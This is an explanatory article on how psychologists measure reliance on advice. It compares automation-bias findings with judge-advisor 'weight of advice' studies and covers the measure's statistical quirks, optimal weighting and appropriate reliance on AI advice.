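# Automation bias and human advice-taking compared by weight of advice

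## Two ways of studying reliance on advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking carefully, which leads to errors when the aid is wrong or gives no alert. The term comes from research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, and researchers now also apply it to medical software and AI tools. Psychologists who study judgment have separately examined how people use advice from other people. Their best-known finding is the opposite tendency, in which people give others' estimates too little weight compared with their own.

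The two findings can't be compared directly, because the researchers set different tasks and measured reliance differently. Together they suggest that people trust machines too much and one another too little, which may be true, but neither body of work shows it. A fair comparison needs the same measure for both. The usual candidate is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it. Researchers can use this measure to test whether reliance on advice labeled as a machine's differs in kind from reliance on advice labeled as a person's, or only in degree.

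### Automation bias

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias with colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center and several universities. *Automation Bias*, their study of pilots in cockpits with electronic displays, applies the term to errors people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb, and the rule here is roughly "do what the computer indicates". On this definition, heavy use of an aid is not in itself a bias. A pilot who checks a warning against the gauges before acting on it relies on the aid without showing automation bias.

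In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. A commission error is acting on an aid's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite contrary evidence in plain view. For example, a driver follows the navigation system into a one-way street, past a no-entry sign. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it. For example, a writer sends a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spelling checker underlined nothing. The writer received no advice, but took the lack of underlining as a sign that the text was correct.

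Many authors now use the term more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as an individual's tendency to over-rely on an automated system. This definition is easier to apply to a modern AI tool, but it requires knowing how much reliance would have been right, whereas Mosier and Skitka's mostly requires knowing whether the person checked. Their definition also points to attention as part of the explanation, a link that is central to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010).

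Skitka goes further and calls automation bias "something unique to automated decision making contexts". The claim rests on a comparison between students who ran a simulated cockpit with an automated monitoring aid and students who ran it without one. Those with the aid missed more of the events that it failed to announce. This is good evidence that general carelessness is not the explanation, but it doesn't show whether a human assistant with the same record would have had the same effect. Another of Skitka's experiments put a second person in the simulated cockpit, but as a co-pilot who worked alongside the aid. No group got its prompts from a colleague instead of the computer. "Unique" therefore means only that the extra misses do not appear when people work unaided, which is much weaker than saying that people treat machines differently from how they treat other people.

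### The judge-advisor system

Research on human advice grew out of a gap between two older fields. Psychologists who studied group decisions mostly studied groups of equals, while those who studied individual decisions had people solve problems alone. Neither approach covered a patient who asks for a second opinion, or a manager who listens to a consultant and then decides alone. Treffenstädt's doctoral dissertation, *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (2017), describes how Sniezek and Buckley introduced the judge-advisor system to fill this gap in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). In this system, one participant, the judge, is responsible for the answer, and at least one advisor gives an opinion but has no say in the outcome.

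The judge reads a question and gives an estimate without help. The judge then sees the advisor's estimate and gives a final one, which may be the same as the first, the same as the advisor's or any other value. The researcher compares the judge's two estimates to see how much the advice changed the judge's answer.

In Yaniv's *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004), for example, undergraduates answered fifteen questions about the dates of historical events, such as the year the Suez Canal opened. They then went through the same questions again, this time seeing their own earlier answer next to one from an advisor labeled by letter, such as "advisor K". In Yaniv's sample question about the canal, the student's first answer is 1905 and the advisor's is 1830. (The canal opened in 1869, so the midpoint of the two answers, 1867.5, is much closer than either.) The advisors were other students,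 whose answers the computer drew at random from a pool Yaniv had collected earlier. Nobody learned the correct dates during the experiment. Each final answer with better than average accuracy earned a small bonus, so the students had a reason to use the advice well.

Researchers deliberately ask questions with numerical answers, such as a date or a price. The judge can change such an answer by any amount, so each question can yield a weight. If the judge has to pick between options, the researcher can only count how often the final decision matches the advice, and Treffenstädt notes that this count becomes precise only after many decisions.

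The main result of this research is egocentric discounting: judges give advice less weight, relative to their own estimate, than they should for the most accurate result. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, built their account of advice-taking around this finding and attributed it to people knowing the reasons behind their own opinion but not those behind the advisor's. Bednarik and Schultze (2015) explain in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* that when judge and advisor are equally competent, or the judge has no valid information about who is better, the right policy is to average the two estimates, which gives the advice a weight of one half. Judges typically move only around 30% of the way toward the advice, according to earlier work that Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) cite in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*.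 Treffenstädt considers egocentric discounting one of the most robust findings in the field. Researchers have observed it in both novices and experts, and even when judges got feedback on their performance.

### Too much reliance and too little

The advisor was a machine in the cockpit studies and a person in the judge-advisor studies, but the studies also differed in many other ways, so the type of advisor may not explain the contrast between them.

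Skitka's participants kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a set of gauges and a map, so their attention was scarce and following the aid seemed to save some. Yaniv's students had one question on the screen and no other task. The cockpit participants could also check the aid against their gauges. They knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was not, so it is easy to say when following the aid was a mistake. Yaniv's students could check advice on a question about the Suez Canal, for example, only against their own memory.

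An operator whose aid recommends pressing a button can only press it or not, so a mild inclination to follow the aid can appear as full compliance. In a numerical task, the same inclination would appear as a small shift toward the advice. Commission errors also occur only when the aid is wrong, so counting them can reveal too much reliance but not too little, because an operator who ignores a correct prompt adds nothing to the count. Weight of advice measures reliance on both good and bad advice.

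The quality of the advice also differs. Skitka's aid announced 94 of every 100 events. A randomly chosen fellow student guessing at a date is a much less reliable source, so part of the gap between the two literatures could arise because people sensibly rely more on better advice.

The order of events also differs. A judge commits to a number before receiving any advice, whereas an operator may receive the aid's advice before forming a view. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) tested this difference with human advice by comparing people who formed their own opinion first with people who did not.

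Each literature also contains a result that casts doubt on the simple account that people rely too much on machines and too little on other people. In the automation bias literature, Skitka gave participants written scenarios that showed a computer's recommendation beside a gauge reading and stated the reliability of each. The participants showed no systematic preference for the computer. In the advice-taking literature, Yaniv cites an experiment by Lim and O'Connor (1995) in which forecasters gave their own predictions more weight than statistical forecasts, so they discounted advice even though it didn't come from a person. Neither result settles much, because neither experiment compared a machine's advice with a person's.

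### The same advice under two labels

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue that a proper comparison needs the response to a human advisor as a baseline, since people discount human advice anyway. Many earlier experiments lacked this baseline and asked people to choose between their own judgment and an algorithm's. Someone who picks their own answer may distrust algorithms or may simply trust themselves too much, and the choice looks the same either way.

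The quality of the advice has to match as well. Patients who follow a doctor's recommendation more often than a computer's may believe, perhaps correctly, that the doctor is more accurate. Logg and colleagues therefore kept the advice identical and varied only the source label (person or machine). In one experiment, participants guessed the weight of a person in a photograph and then received the advice "163 pounds". Some read that an algorithm had computed the figure from the estimates of participants in a past study. Others read that it was the average estimate of participants in a past experiment. Both descriptions were true because averaging is a simple algorithm. If the two groups give the advice different weight on average, the difference must come from what they inferred from the label, not from the accuracy of the advice.

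The judge-advisor system is well suited to comparing human and algorithmic advice. Treffenstädt points out that in many of its experiments the advisor is only a series of numbers, generated by a computer or taken from an earlier study, and that the judge never meets anyone. Little more than a line of text presents the advisor as a person, so researchers can replace that line with one about an algorithm without changing anything else in the procedure.

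A weakness of this method is that a label conveys more than whether the source is a person or a machine. In some of Logg and colleagues' experiments the human source was a single other participant, and in another it was the combined forecast of 275 people. A judge has good reason to expect better advice from 275 people than from one. Similarly, "an algorithm" could be anything from a spreadsheet formula to a large trained model. Judges may therefore give different weight to advice under two labels because of their beliefs about its quality, and such beliefs would also produce a difference between two human advisors.

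### Degree and kind

Suppose, with invented figures, that people give a piece of advice an average weight of 0.30 when it is labelled as a person's and 0.40 when it is labelled as a machine's. The difference is one of degree if only the average changes, and people still respond in the same ways, from the same causes, and circumstances affect their responses in the same way. If any of these also differs, the difference is one of kind. The distinction matters in practice because, if the difference is only one of degree, what psychologists know about correcting people's use of a colleague's advice should largely carry over to a computer's. If it is one of kind, some of that knowledge will not apply, and it would be useful to know which part.

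A single discrepancy is enough to establish a difference of kind, and with enough participants, researchers will nearly always find a trivial one. It seems reasonable to require that the discrepancy be large enough to change a prediction about what people will do.

Four tests follow from the definition, covering the pattern of responses, the effect of circumstances, the causes, and the behavior that the weight of advice does not measure.

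The pattern of responses needs a separate test because an average doesn't show how individuals responded. A mean weight of 0.40 can arise when everyone moves 40% of the way toward the advice, or when four people in ten adopt the advice outright and the other six ignore it. In the second case, the average looks like moderate discounting, but the four who adopt the advice may be doing just what the cockpit researchers worried about.

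The weight a judge gives to advice may depend on the difficulty of the question, the judge's expertise, how far the advice lies from the judge's first estimate and whether the judge has seen the advisor make a mistake. If reliance on machines and reliance on people differ only in degree, each of these circumstances should move both weights in the same direction and by a similar amount. If seeing one mistake sharply reduced the weight of a machine's advice but did not change the weight of a colleague's, the difference would be one of kind, even if the two weights had been equal beforehand. However, most weights lie between 0 and 1, so a factor that raises reliance may appear to have less effect for a source that people already follow closely, because its weight has little room to rise.

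Equal weights can also have unrelated causes. A judge might discount a colleague's estimate out of confidence in their own reasoning, and discount a computer's by the same amount out of suspicion that the program has no information about the case. A remedy that worked for one cause would probably do little about the other.

Computing a weight of advice requires a first estimate, a piece of advice and a final estimate, so the measure misses some kinds of reliance. A letter writer whose spelling checker underlined nothing supplies none of the three, and neither does a driver who lets a navigation system choose the whole route before thinking about it. People could treat advice labeled as human and advice labeled as computer-generated identically in every judge-advisor experiment and still check a colleague's work more often than a computer's.

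## How the weight of advice is calculated

The formula for the weight of advice is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives the example of a judge who starts at 150, sees advice of 163 and settles on 155. The judge moved 5 of the 13 points between the first estimate and the advice, so the weight is 5/13, or 0.38. The measure is called a weight because the formula can be rearranged to make the final estimate a weighted average of the other two numbers, in this case with 38% of the weight on 163 and 62% on 150.

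Weight of advice is a share, so it has no units, and a researcher can compare a study about estimating body weights with one about estimating historical dates. Bailey and colleagues relied on this when they combined 346 results from 129 datasets, including only studies that used the formula or a variant of it. The measure is so widely used that its quirks affect most of what psychologists know about numerical advice.

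One common variant ignores the direction of the shift and divides its size by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, a study in which people estimated flight distances, illustrates this version with a first estimate of 400 km, advice of 500 km and a final estimate of 450 km. Both versions give a weight of 0.5. But if the judge moves away from the advice, to 350 km, the original formula gives −0.5 and the variant still gives 0.5. Such shifts are probably rare, but they would matter in a comparison of sources if some people react against advice because a computer produced it, since their distrust would appear as reliance under the variant.

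### Agreement and near agreement

When the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Researchers usually drop these cases. Such cases made up 0.67% of the observations in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* excluded sixteen trials, or 2%, for this reason. The advice in that study was always the correct answer, so the excluded trials were those in which the participant's first estimate was already right.

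When the advice matches a person's first estimate, the formula for weight of advice gives zero divided by zero, and the case drops out of the data. Most advisors are fallible, so some of the missing cases are shared mistakes. Suppose a clerk estimates that a repair will cost $900, a program independently gives the same figure, and the true cost is $1,500. The clerk may well stop checking, which is the sort of behavior that worries researchers on automation bias, but the case is not counted. Few cases are lost when people guess freely on a wide scale, but more may be lost with a five-point rating, where a person and a program will often give the same answer.

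Agreement also has effects that the change in a person's estimate doesn't measure. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022) found in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* that when a high-quality advisor largely agrees with people, their estimates barely change but their confidence rises significantly. Since most people are already overconfident, this can make their calibration worse.

If the gap between the initial estimate and the advice is small but not zero, the weight can be far out of range. A judge who starts at 162, sees advice of 163 and ends at 165 gets a weight of 3/1, or 3. The judge probably just rounded to the nearest five, but taken literally, the result means they gave the advice three times full weight and their own estimate a weight of −2. A judge who started at 150, saw the same advice and ended at 165 would get a weight of 15/13, or 1.15, which is still out of range but by much less.

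When participants type their answers, weights below 0 or above 1 are uncommon, making up 2.67% of observations in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* and about 3% in *Vigilant conservatism*. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports a far higher share, about 26%. Its 89 participants judged the proportions of blue and orange in a display by clicking on a slider, saw a computer's recommendation on a second slider and then answered again. Love and colleagues attribute the higher share to many recommendations being so close to the first answer that a slight slip of the mouse was enough to carry the second answer past one end of the gap. Consistent with this, weights above 1 made up 14.3% of responses when the recommendations were accurate, but only 6.9% in the phase when they were often far off.

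### Truncation and exclusion

The usual remedy is truncation, also called Winsorizing, in which the researcher changes every weight above 1 to 1 and every weight below 0 to 0. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* argues for it on the grounds that a judge has no reason to give advice more than 100% of the weight. Truncation also limits how far one extreme weight can shift the mean. If nine judges have a weight of 0.3 and a tenth has a weight of 3, the mean is 0.57 before truncation and 0.37 after it. Without truncation, one person's rounding could create or hide a difference between two sources.

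Truncation can shrink the measured difference between sources because it removes errors on one side only. Suppose people intend to adopt a computer's advice in full and to ignore a colleague's, but imprecise responses make half of the weights 0.2 too high and the other half 0.2 too low. The true means are 1 and 0. Truncation turns the computer's weights into 0.8 and 1, with a mean of 0.9, and the colleague's into 0 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.1. The difference between the sources shrinks from 1 to 0.8. Logg and colleagues truncated their weights before they compared the algorithm label with the human one. This protected the comparison from a few stray answers but may have understated the difference.

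Some overshooting may also be deliberate. A judge who believes a program usually guesses too low could sensibly start at 150, see the program's advice of 163 and answer 168. Truncation changes this judge's weight from 1.38 to 1, which makes it look as if the judge simply adopted the advice.

When data are as noisy as those of Love and colleagues, truncation can even change the apparent pattern of responses. Their truncated weights had peaks at 0 and 1, as if many people had either ignored the recommendation or adopted it outright, but the raw weights had no such peaks. Love and colleagues concluded that similar peaks in an influential earlier study, by Soll and Larrick (2009), were mostly real, because only 4.6% of that study's weights had been out of range.

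Researchers can also exclude the troublesome trials. *Vigilant conservatism* removed every case in which the final estimate fell outside the gap between the first estimate and the advice. Another rule drops all trials in which the gap is smaller than some threshold, such as five units. This removes the most unstable ratios, but people respond differently to advice that is close to their own estimate. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, had students estimate distances between European capitals, then gave them advice that differed from their first estimate by 5% to 75%. In the first experiment, students ignored the nearest advice about 80% of the time, though it raised their confidence. Dropping those trials would have raised the average weight and removed the cases in which the advice mainly reassured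 people.

Excluding trials where the advice is close to the judge's first estimate can distort a comparison if one source agrees with the judges more often than the other. When an accurate program advises competent people, many trials will have small gaps and be excluded, so the program's average will include only the disagreements. Experiments that put two labels on identical advice largely avoid this problem. If the judges give their first estimates before they see the label, chance alone determines which group has more small gaps.

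### The mean of ratios and the regression weight

A researcher can also plot each shift against its gap and fit a straight line through the origin, instead of calculating a ratio for each trial. The slope of the line is a regression weight. Like the ordinary weight, it is 0 if people never change their estimates and 1 if they always adopt the advice, but the two weights can be very different for the same data.

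For example, if one trial has a gap of 2 and a shift of 2, and another has a gap of 20 and a shift of 4, the ratios of shift to gap are 1 and 0.2, and their mean is 0.60. The slope is the sum of each gap times its shift, divided by the sum of the squared gaps. This gives (4 + 80) / (4 + 400), or about 0.21. The slope is also an average of the two ratios, but it weights each ratio by the square of its gap, so the trial with the larger gap counts a hundred times as much as the other.

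Which figure is better depends on the question. The mean of ratios counts every decision equally, even one where the whole shift was two units and might have been rounding. The slope mostly reflects decisions where people and the advisor are far apart, which is often where the choice matters most.

A small gap between the initial estimate and the advice distorts the slope less than it distorts the mean ratio. For the judge who went from 150 to 155 and the one who went from 162 to 165, both given advice of 163, the untruncated mean ratio is 1.69 and the slope is 0.40. Love and colleagues suggest that the slope may be the better measure because it uses the out-of-range answers, while truncation discards information and probably introduces bias.

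Very large gaps can distort the regression slope. Suppose a hundred trials have gaps of 15 and weights of 0.3, and one more judge types 1,500 instead of 150, sees advice of 163 and then answers 155. The truncated mean rises only from 0.30 to 0.31, but the slope jumps to almost 1 because the typing error creates a gap of 1,337, which outweighs all the other trials. Regression also leaves out cases of exact agreement, such as the clerk and the program that agree on $900, because a trial with a gap of zero adds nothing to either sum.

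Regression can handle several advisors at once, while the simple ratio cannot because there is no single gap to divide by. It can also allow for differences between people and between questions. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, propose a model in which the weight can be above or below average for each person and each question, and can also vary with the source of the advice. Kämmer (2023) reports that Dalal and Baines (2023) also want the field to rely less on formulas. Dalal and Baines recommend polynomial regression, which can include curved relationships as well as straight ones.

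### Two rankings from one experiment

The choice of measure can change which source people appear to rely on most. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 participants played city managers who forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant program. After a first forecast, they saw advice from "enterprise AI" (described as the city's decision-support system), "personal AI" (an outside assistant) or a human expert. The researchers had set all the advice beforehand, so none of it came from an AI system or expert. Each participant had two rounds with each source alone, for 138 rounds per source.

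A regression weight was calculated for each source by pooling all its rounds. Ordinary ratios were also calculated as a supplement. Ratios with gaps below five units were dropped, and the rest were truncated to the range from 0 to 1, then averaged within each participant and across participants.

| Source of advice | Pooled regression weight (95% interval) | Average truncated ratio |
|---|---|---|
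| Enterprise AI | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

The regression weight is highest for enterprise AI and equal for the other two, while the average ratio is highest for the human expert and lowest for enterprise AI. All three regression weights are above one half, the appropriate weight for advice that is as good as a person's own estimate, and all three ratios are below it. The same people could therefore be described as relying heavily on advice or as discounting it.

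Truncation and exclusion don't explain the reversal. Liu and Sinchaisri repeated the ratio calculation with four different minimum gaps, each with and without truncation, and the human expert always ranked first and enterprise AI last. The human expert's figure varied only between 0.42 and 0.45. The remaining explanation is that large gaps influence the regression weight more. Since that weight is higher than the average ratio for every source, participants must have moved a larger share of the way toward the advice when it was far from their first forecast, and this effect was strongest for enterprise AI.

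Neither ranking is firm, because the intervals around the regression weights overlap almost entirely and none of the differences between the average ratios is statistically significant. Adding five participants whom the main analysis had left out raises the regression weight for enterprise AI from 0.65 to 0.70, a large change for so few people. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the label. Everyone saw enterprise AI first, then personal AI, then the human expert, with different forecasting tasks for each, and learned the correct answer after every round. Differences between the tasks, or what participants had learned in earlier rounds, could have produced either ranking.

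A finding is more convincing if it holds under both measures, as algorithm appreciation did in one reanalysis. Rebholz (2023) applied the mixed-effects model to an experiment in which Logg and colleagues had given advice to laypeople and to national security experts. Laypeople still gave more weight to advice labeled as an algorithm's than to advice labeled as a person's, while the experts weighted the two about equally.

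## When a weight counts as too much or too little

To call a weight too high or too low, a researcher needs a benchmark, usually the weight that would make the final estimates as accurate as possible. Suppose people give a program's advice a weight of 0.45 and a colleague's a weight of 0.30. If the program is much more accurate than the people it advises, 0.45 is too low, even though the higher figure may look like automation bias.

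### The most accurate weight

Assume that the judge and the advisor are both unbiased, so that their errors average out to zero over many questions. Let J be the spread (standard deviation) of the judge's errors and A the spread of the advisor's. Let r be the correlation between the two sets of errors, which is 0 if they are independent and positive if judge and advisor tend to err in the same direction. A judge who gives the advice a weight of w keeps a share 1 − w of their own error and takes on a share w of the advisor's. Squaring this mixture and averaging over many questions gives:

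expected squared error = (1 − w)²J² + w²A² + 2w(1 − w)rJA

The error is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero. Solving for w gives:

best weight = (J² − rJA) / (J² + A² − 2rJA)

This is a standard result in forecasting. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, credits the solution for two forecasts to Bates and Granger (1969). The result depends on scoring errors by their squares. The best weight can be quite different if, for example, guessing too low does more harm than guessing too high.

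When the errors are independent, the formula simplifies to J² / (J² + A²). The table shows three cases, with the judge's expected squared error set to 1.

| Advisor's error spread | Best weight | Error at the best weight | Error at a weight of 0.45 | Error if the judge adopts the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the judge's | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Equal to the judge's | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
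| Double the judge's | 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.11 | 4.00 |

A weight of 0.45 is far too low for the best of these advisors, about right for the second and too high for the worst. The judge would do better to adopt the best advisor's estimate outright and ignore the worst advisor's. Bednarik and Schultze calculate that taking the more accurate estimate whole beats averaging the two when their error variances differ by more than a factor of three. Error variance is the square of the spread, so an advisor with half the judge's spread has a quarter of the variance and passes this threshold. Someone who copies every answer from a very accurate program may therefore be using it quite well.

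Moderate discounting also reduces accuracy less than one might expect. If judge and advisor are equally accurate, the typical weight of about 0.30 leaves an error of 0.58, against a minimum of 0.50, so the judge gets 84% of the possible improvement. If the advisor's spread is half the judge's, the same weight gets only 61% of the possible improvement.

Correlated errors change the best weight only if one party is more accurate than the other. If both are equally accurate, the judge should still average the two estimates, though averaging helps less. Otherwise, correlation shifts the best weight toward the more accurate estimate and can push it outside the usual range of 0 to 1. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016), which treats the same problem for scientific measurements, shows that the less accurate estimate should get no weight when the correlation equals the smaller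 spread divided by the larger, and a negative weight above that. If the advisor's spread is half the judge's, the best weight on the advice is 0.8 with independent errors, 1 at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.33 at a correlation of 0.8. At 0.8, the judge should move past the advice, because both probably err in the same direction and the judge errs further.

### An algorithm that deserved full weight

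Logg and colleagues compared actual weights with a benchmark in a visual estimation experiment with 671 participants. Some participants received the estimate of one person, picked at random from 314 participants in an earlier study. Others received advice from an algorithm that averaged all 314 estimates. Here the two sources could give different advice, so one could be more accurate than the other.

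The benchmark was the usual 0.5 for the single person and 1 for the algorithm. The formula gives almost the same weight for the algorithm, because averaging 314 independent errors divides their variance by 314, which makes the best weight 314/315, or 0.997.

Participants gave the algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.34 and the person's 0.24. The benchmark weights were 1 for the algorithm and 0.5 for the person, so participants fell further short with the algorithm (by 0.66) than with the person (by 0.26). Logg and colleagues print these shortfalls in a passage where a reader could easily mistake them for weights. The same participants thus showed algorithm appreciation while heavily discounting the algorithm's advice.

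Participants ended up more accurate with the algorithm's advice than with the person's, despite the larger shortfall. If errors are independent, a judge who uses exactly the average weight is left with 44% of their original squared error after the algorithm's advice and 64% after the person's. The lowest possible figures are 0.3% and 50%, so participants with the algorithm missed far more of the possible reduction in error.

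The two benchmarks differ only because of the averaging. An average of 314 estimates would deserve the same weight of nearly 1 if a person had calculated it by hand. Because the label and the number of people behind the advice changed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the difference between 0.34 and 0.24. It suggests that participants responded weakly to the quality of the advice, since their weights differed by 0.10 while the benchmarks differ by 0.50.

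### What the judge could have known

The benchmark of 1 assumes that the crowd's errors cancel out. But a picture can mislead all its viewers in the same way, and averaging does not remove a shared error. If the judge makes that error too, the advice improves the judge's estimate less, but the best weight is still 314/315 because any mixture of the two estimates contains the shared error in full.

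The benchmark for the typical participant may be wrong for an expert, because it fails for judges who do not share the crowd's error. Suppose 314 people guess a man's weight from a photograph, and their average is 10 pounds too low because his dark clothes make him look slim. A tailor is not fooled by the clothes but has independent errors with a spread of 10 pounds. The tailor's estimate and the average are then about equally accurate, so the tailor should give the average a weight of about one half.

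A bigger difficulty is that the judge has to know how good the advice is. In the wording Logg and colleagues list for this experiment, the algorithm's advice was "based on estimates of 314 participants", with no mention of averaging. Participants could reasonably have wondered what the algorithm did with those estimates.

Bednarik and Schultze's model shows how much such doubts can matter. Its judge combines the two estimates correctly but may be wrong about who is more accurate. A judge who believes that the advisor's error variance is three times their own will give the advice a weight of 0.25, even if the two are equally good. Logg and colleagues' participants gave the single person almost exactly this weight. They gave the algorithm 0.34, which would follow from a belief that its error variance was about twice their own. These beliefs would be badly wrong, but people who held them would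 be using advice sensibly and might need only accurate information about the advisor.

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can blame poor performance on bias only if participants had the information that a perfectly rational person would need to find the best response. Someone who takes an umbrella because of a forecast has not made a mistake just because the day stays dry. Of the 39 studies Hullman and colleagues examined that reported flaws in how people make decisions with AI help, only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

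Participants could also learn the advisor's accuracy from experience, but few experiments allow it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reviewed 74 studies of people working with AI and found only 10 in which any group received the correct answers as feedback. The typical study was a single session without practice trials. Measured against the stronger of the two alone, people and AI together tended to do better in studies with feedback than in those without it. The evidence is tentative, and no study had varied the feedback experimentally.

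*Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) explains that a weight estimated from a short track record is uncertain, and that this uncertainty adds to the error of the combined forecast. This is why weights that look optimal on past data often do worse than a plain average. Suppose a judge and an advisor are equally accurate and have independent errors, so that the correct weight is 0.5. A judge whose weights scatter randomly around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2 loses as much accuracy as one who always uses 0.3. A judge who has seen only a few outcomes may therefore do well to stay close to 0.5, even if the advisor's true accuracy would justify a different weight.

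### Discounting and automation bias together

Comparing an average weight with any benchmark can hide errors in individual cases. For example, in the first nine of ten trials, the advice might be exactly right and the judge's first estimate off by 10, while in the tenth the judge is exactly right and the advice is off by 10. The best single weight for all ten trials is 0.9. The formula gives the same result, because the judge's average squared error is 90 and the advisor's is 10.

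A judge who always uses a weight of 0.45 gives the advice half the weight it should get. In each of the first nine trials, this judge ends up 5.5 away from the truth instead of 1. But in the tenth trial, the judge starts with a correct answer and wrong advice moves it 4.5 off, which is a commission error. A person can therefore rely too little on an aid overall and still make a mistake by following it.

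The table compares this judge with three others.

| Judge | Average weight of good advice | Weight of bad advice | Average weight overall | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 292.5 |
| Always uses 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 90 |
| Adopts good advice, ignores bad | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Ignores one good piece of advice, adopts everything else | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 200 |

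Three of the judges have the same average weight of 0.90, equal to the benchmark, but their errors range from 0 to 200. The separate weights for good and bad advice distinguish these judges, which is the main reason to report both.

The errors of the judge who always uses 0.45 also have two sources. Using the best constant weight would remove 202.5 of the 292.5, and the other 90 come from treating all advice alike. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a similar split for decisions between options. One loss comes from following an AI system too often or too rarely, and the other comes from failing to tell cases apart. The two losses call for different remedies. A warning to trust the aid less would reduce the error in the tenth trial but increase it in the other nine.

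The framework's standard is a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. If nothing in the tenth trial indicates that the advice is wrong, such a person would still give it a weight of 0.9 and end up 9 off, a worse commission error than the discounting judge's 4.5. A commission error alone therefore does not prove bias. But if a glance at a gauge would have shown that the advice was wrong and the judge did not look, the error fits Mosier and Skitka's definition of automation bias, even if the judge usually gives the aid little weight.

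### Appropriate reliance

Researchers who study AI advice call the goal appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow advice when it is right and not when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found no agreement on how to measure it. Ten of the experiments used a simple count, in which following wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. This count includes people as relying on the AI system even if they had the right answer before they saw that it agreed.

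Another ten used a stricter method that, like the judge-advisor system, starts with an unaided decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the four relevant outcomes. If the first decision was wrong and the advice right, the person can switch (correct AI reliance) or stay (incorrect self-reliance). If the first decision was right and the advice wrong, the person can stay (correct self-reliance) or switch (over-reliance). The share who switch in the first situation and the share who stay in the second correspond to separate weights for good and bad advice.

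*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applies this method to numerical estimates. Participants estimated quantities in pictures, one of which showed 856 jellybeans, and then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, ranging from very low to very high. Advice was good if it was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate. In the group that saw ordinary advice, the weight exceeded 0.5 in 80% of cases with good advice and 61% of cases with bad advice. The figures are 91% and 85% if any shift above 0.01 counts as reliance, and 47% and 32% if only near-complete adoption does. Participants distinguished good advice from bad under each rule, but not well. Across all groups, the average error was 45.7% of the true quantity before the advice and 47.0% after it. Always choosing the better of the first estimate and the advice would have reduced it to 29.0%.

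When numerical advice is sorted into good and bad, some useful reliance is counted as over-reliance. If the truth is 100, the first estimate 80 and the advice 130, the advice is worse than the estimate, but a judge who moves 40% of the way toward it lands on 100. Advice on the opposite side of the truth from the first estimate can help even when it is less accurate. Reporting the average weight for each type of advice, next to the weight that would have been best for that type, would avoid this problem.

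Data on choices between options show the same people relying too little on advice in some cases and too much in others. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI system and it was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it was wrong, they gave up their own correct answer 20% of the time. The system was right in about 62% of the disagreements. On these averages, people chose correctly in only about 52% of them, so they relied on the system too little overall and would have done better by always accepting its answer.

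The balance between relying too little and too much on advice varies with the task and how the advice is presented. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment on question answering, teams missed only 3.9% of their chances to benefit from AI help, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The second figure rose above 10% when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer.

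When accuracy is the only measure, a general increase in reliance can look like better judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the system's verdict, while others also saw explanations, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, or both. The share of correct decisions was 61.8% with the verdict alone and 66.9% with the fullest display. People who saw the fullest display followed correct advice more often (77.4% of the time, compared with 67.8%), but they also overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, compared with 43.8%). They were more willing to agree with the system, which helped because it was usually right. They still did worse than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every verdict.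 Because participants made no decision before seeing the advice, some of those who agreed with it may have reached the same view by themselves.

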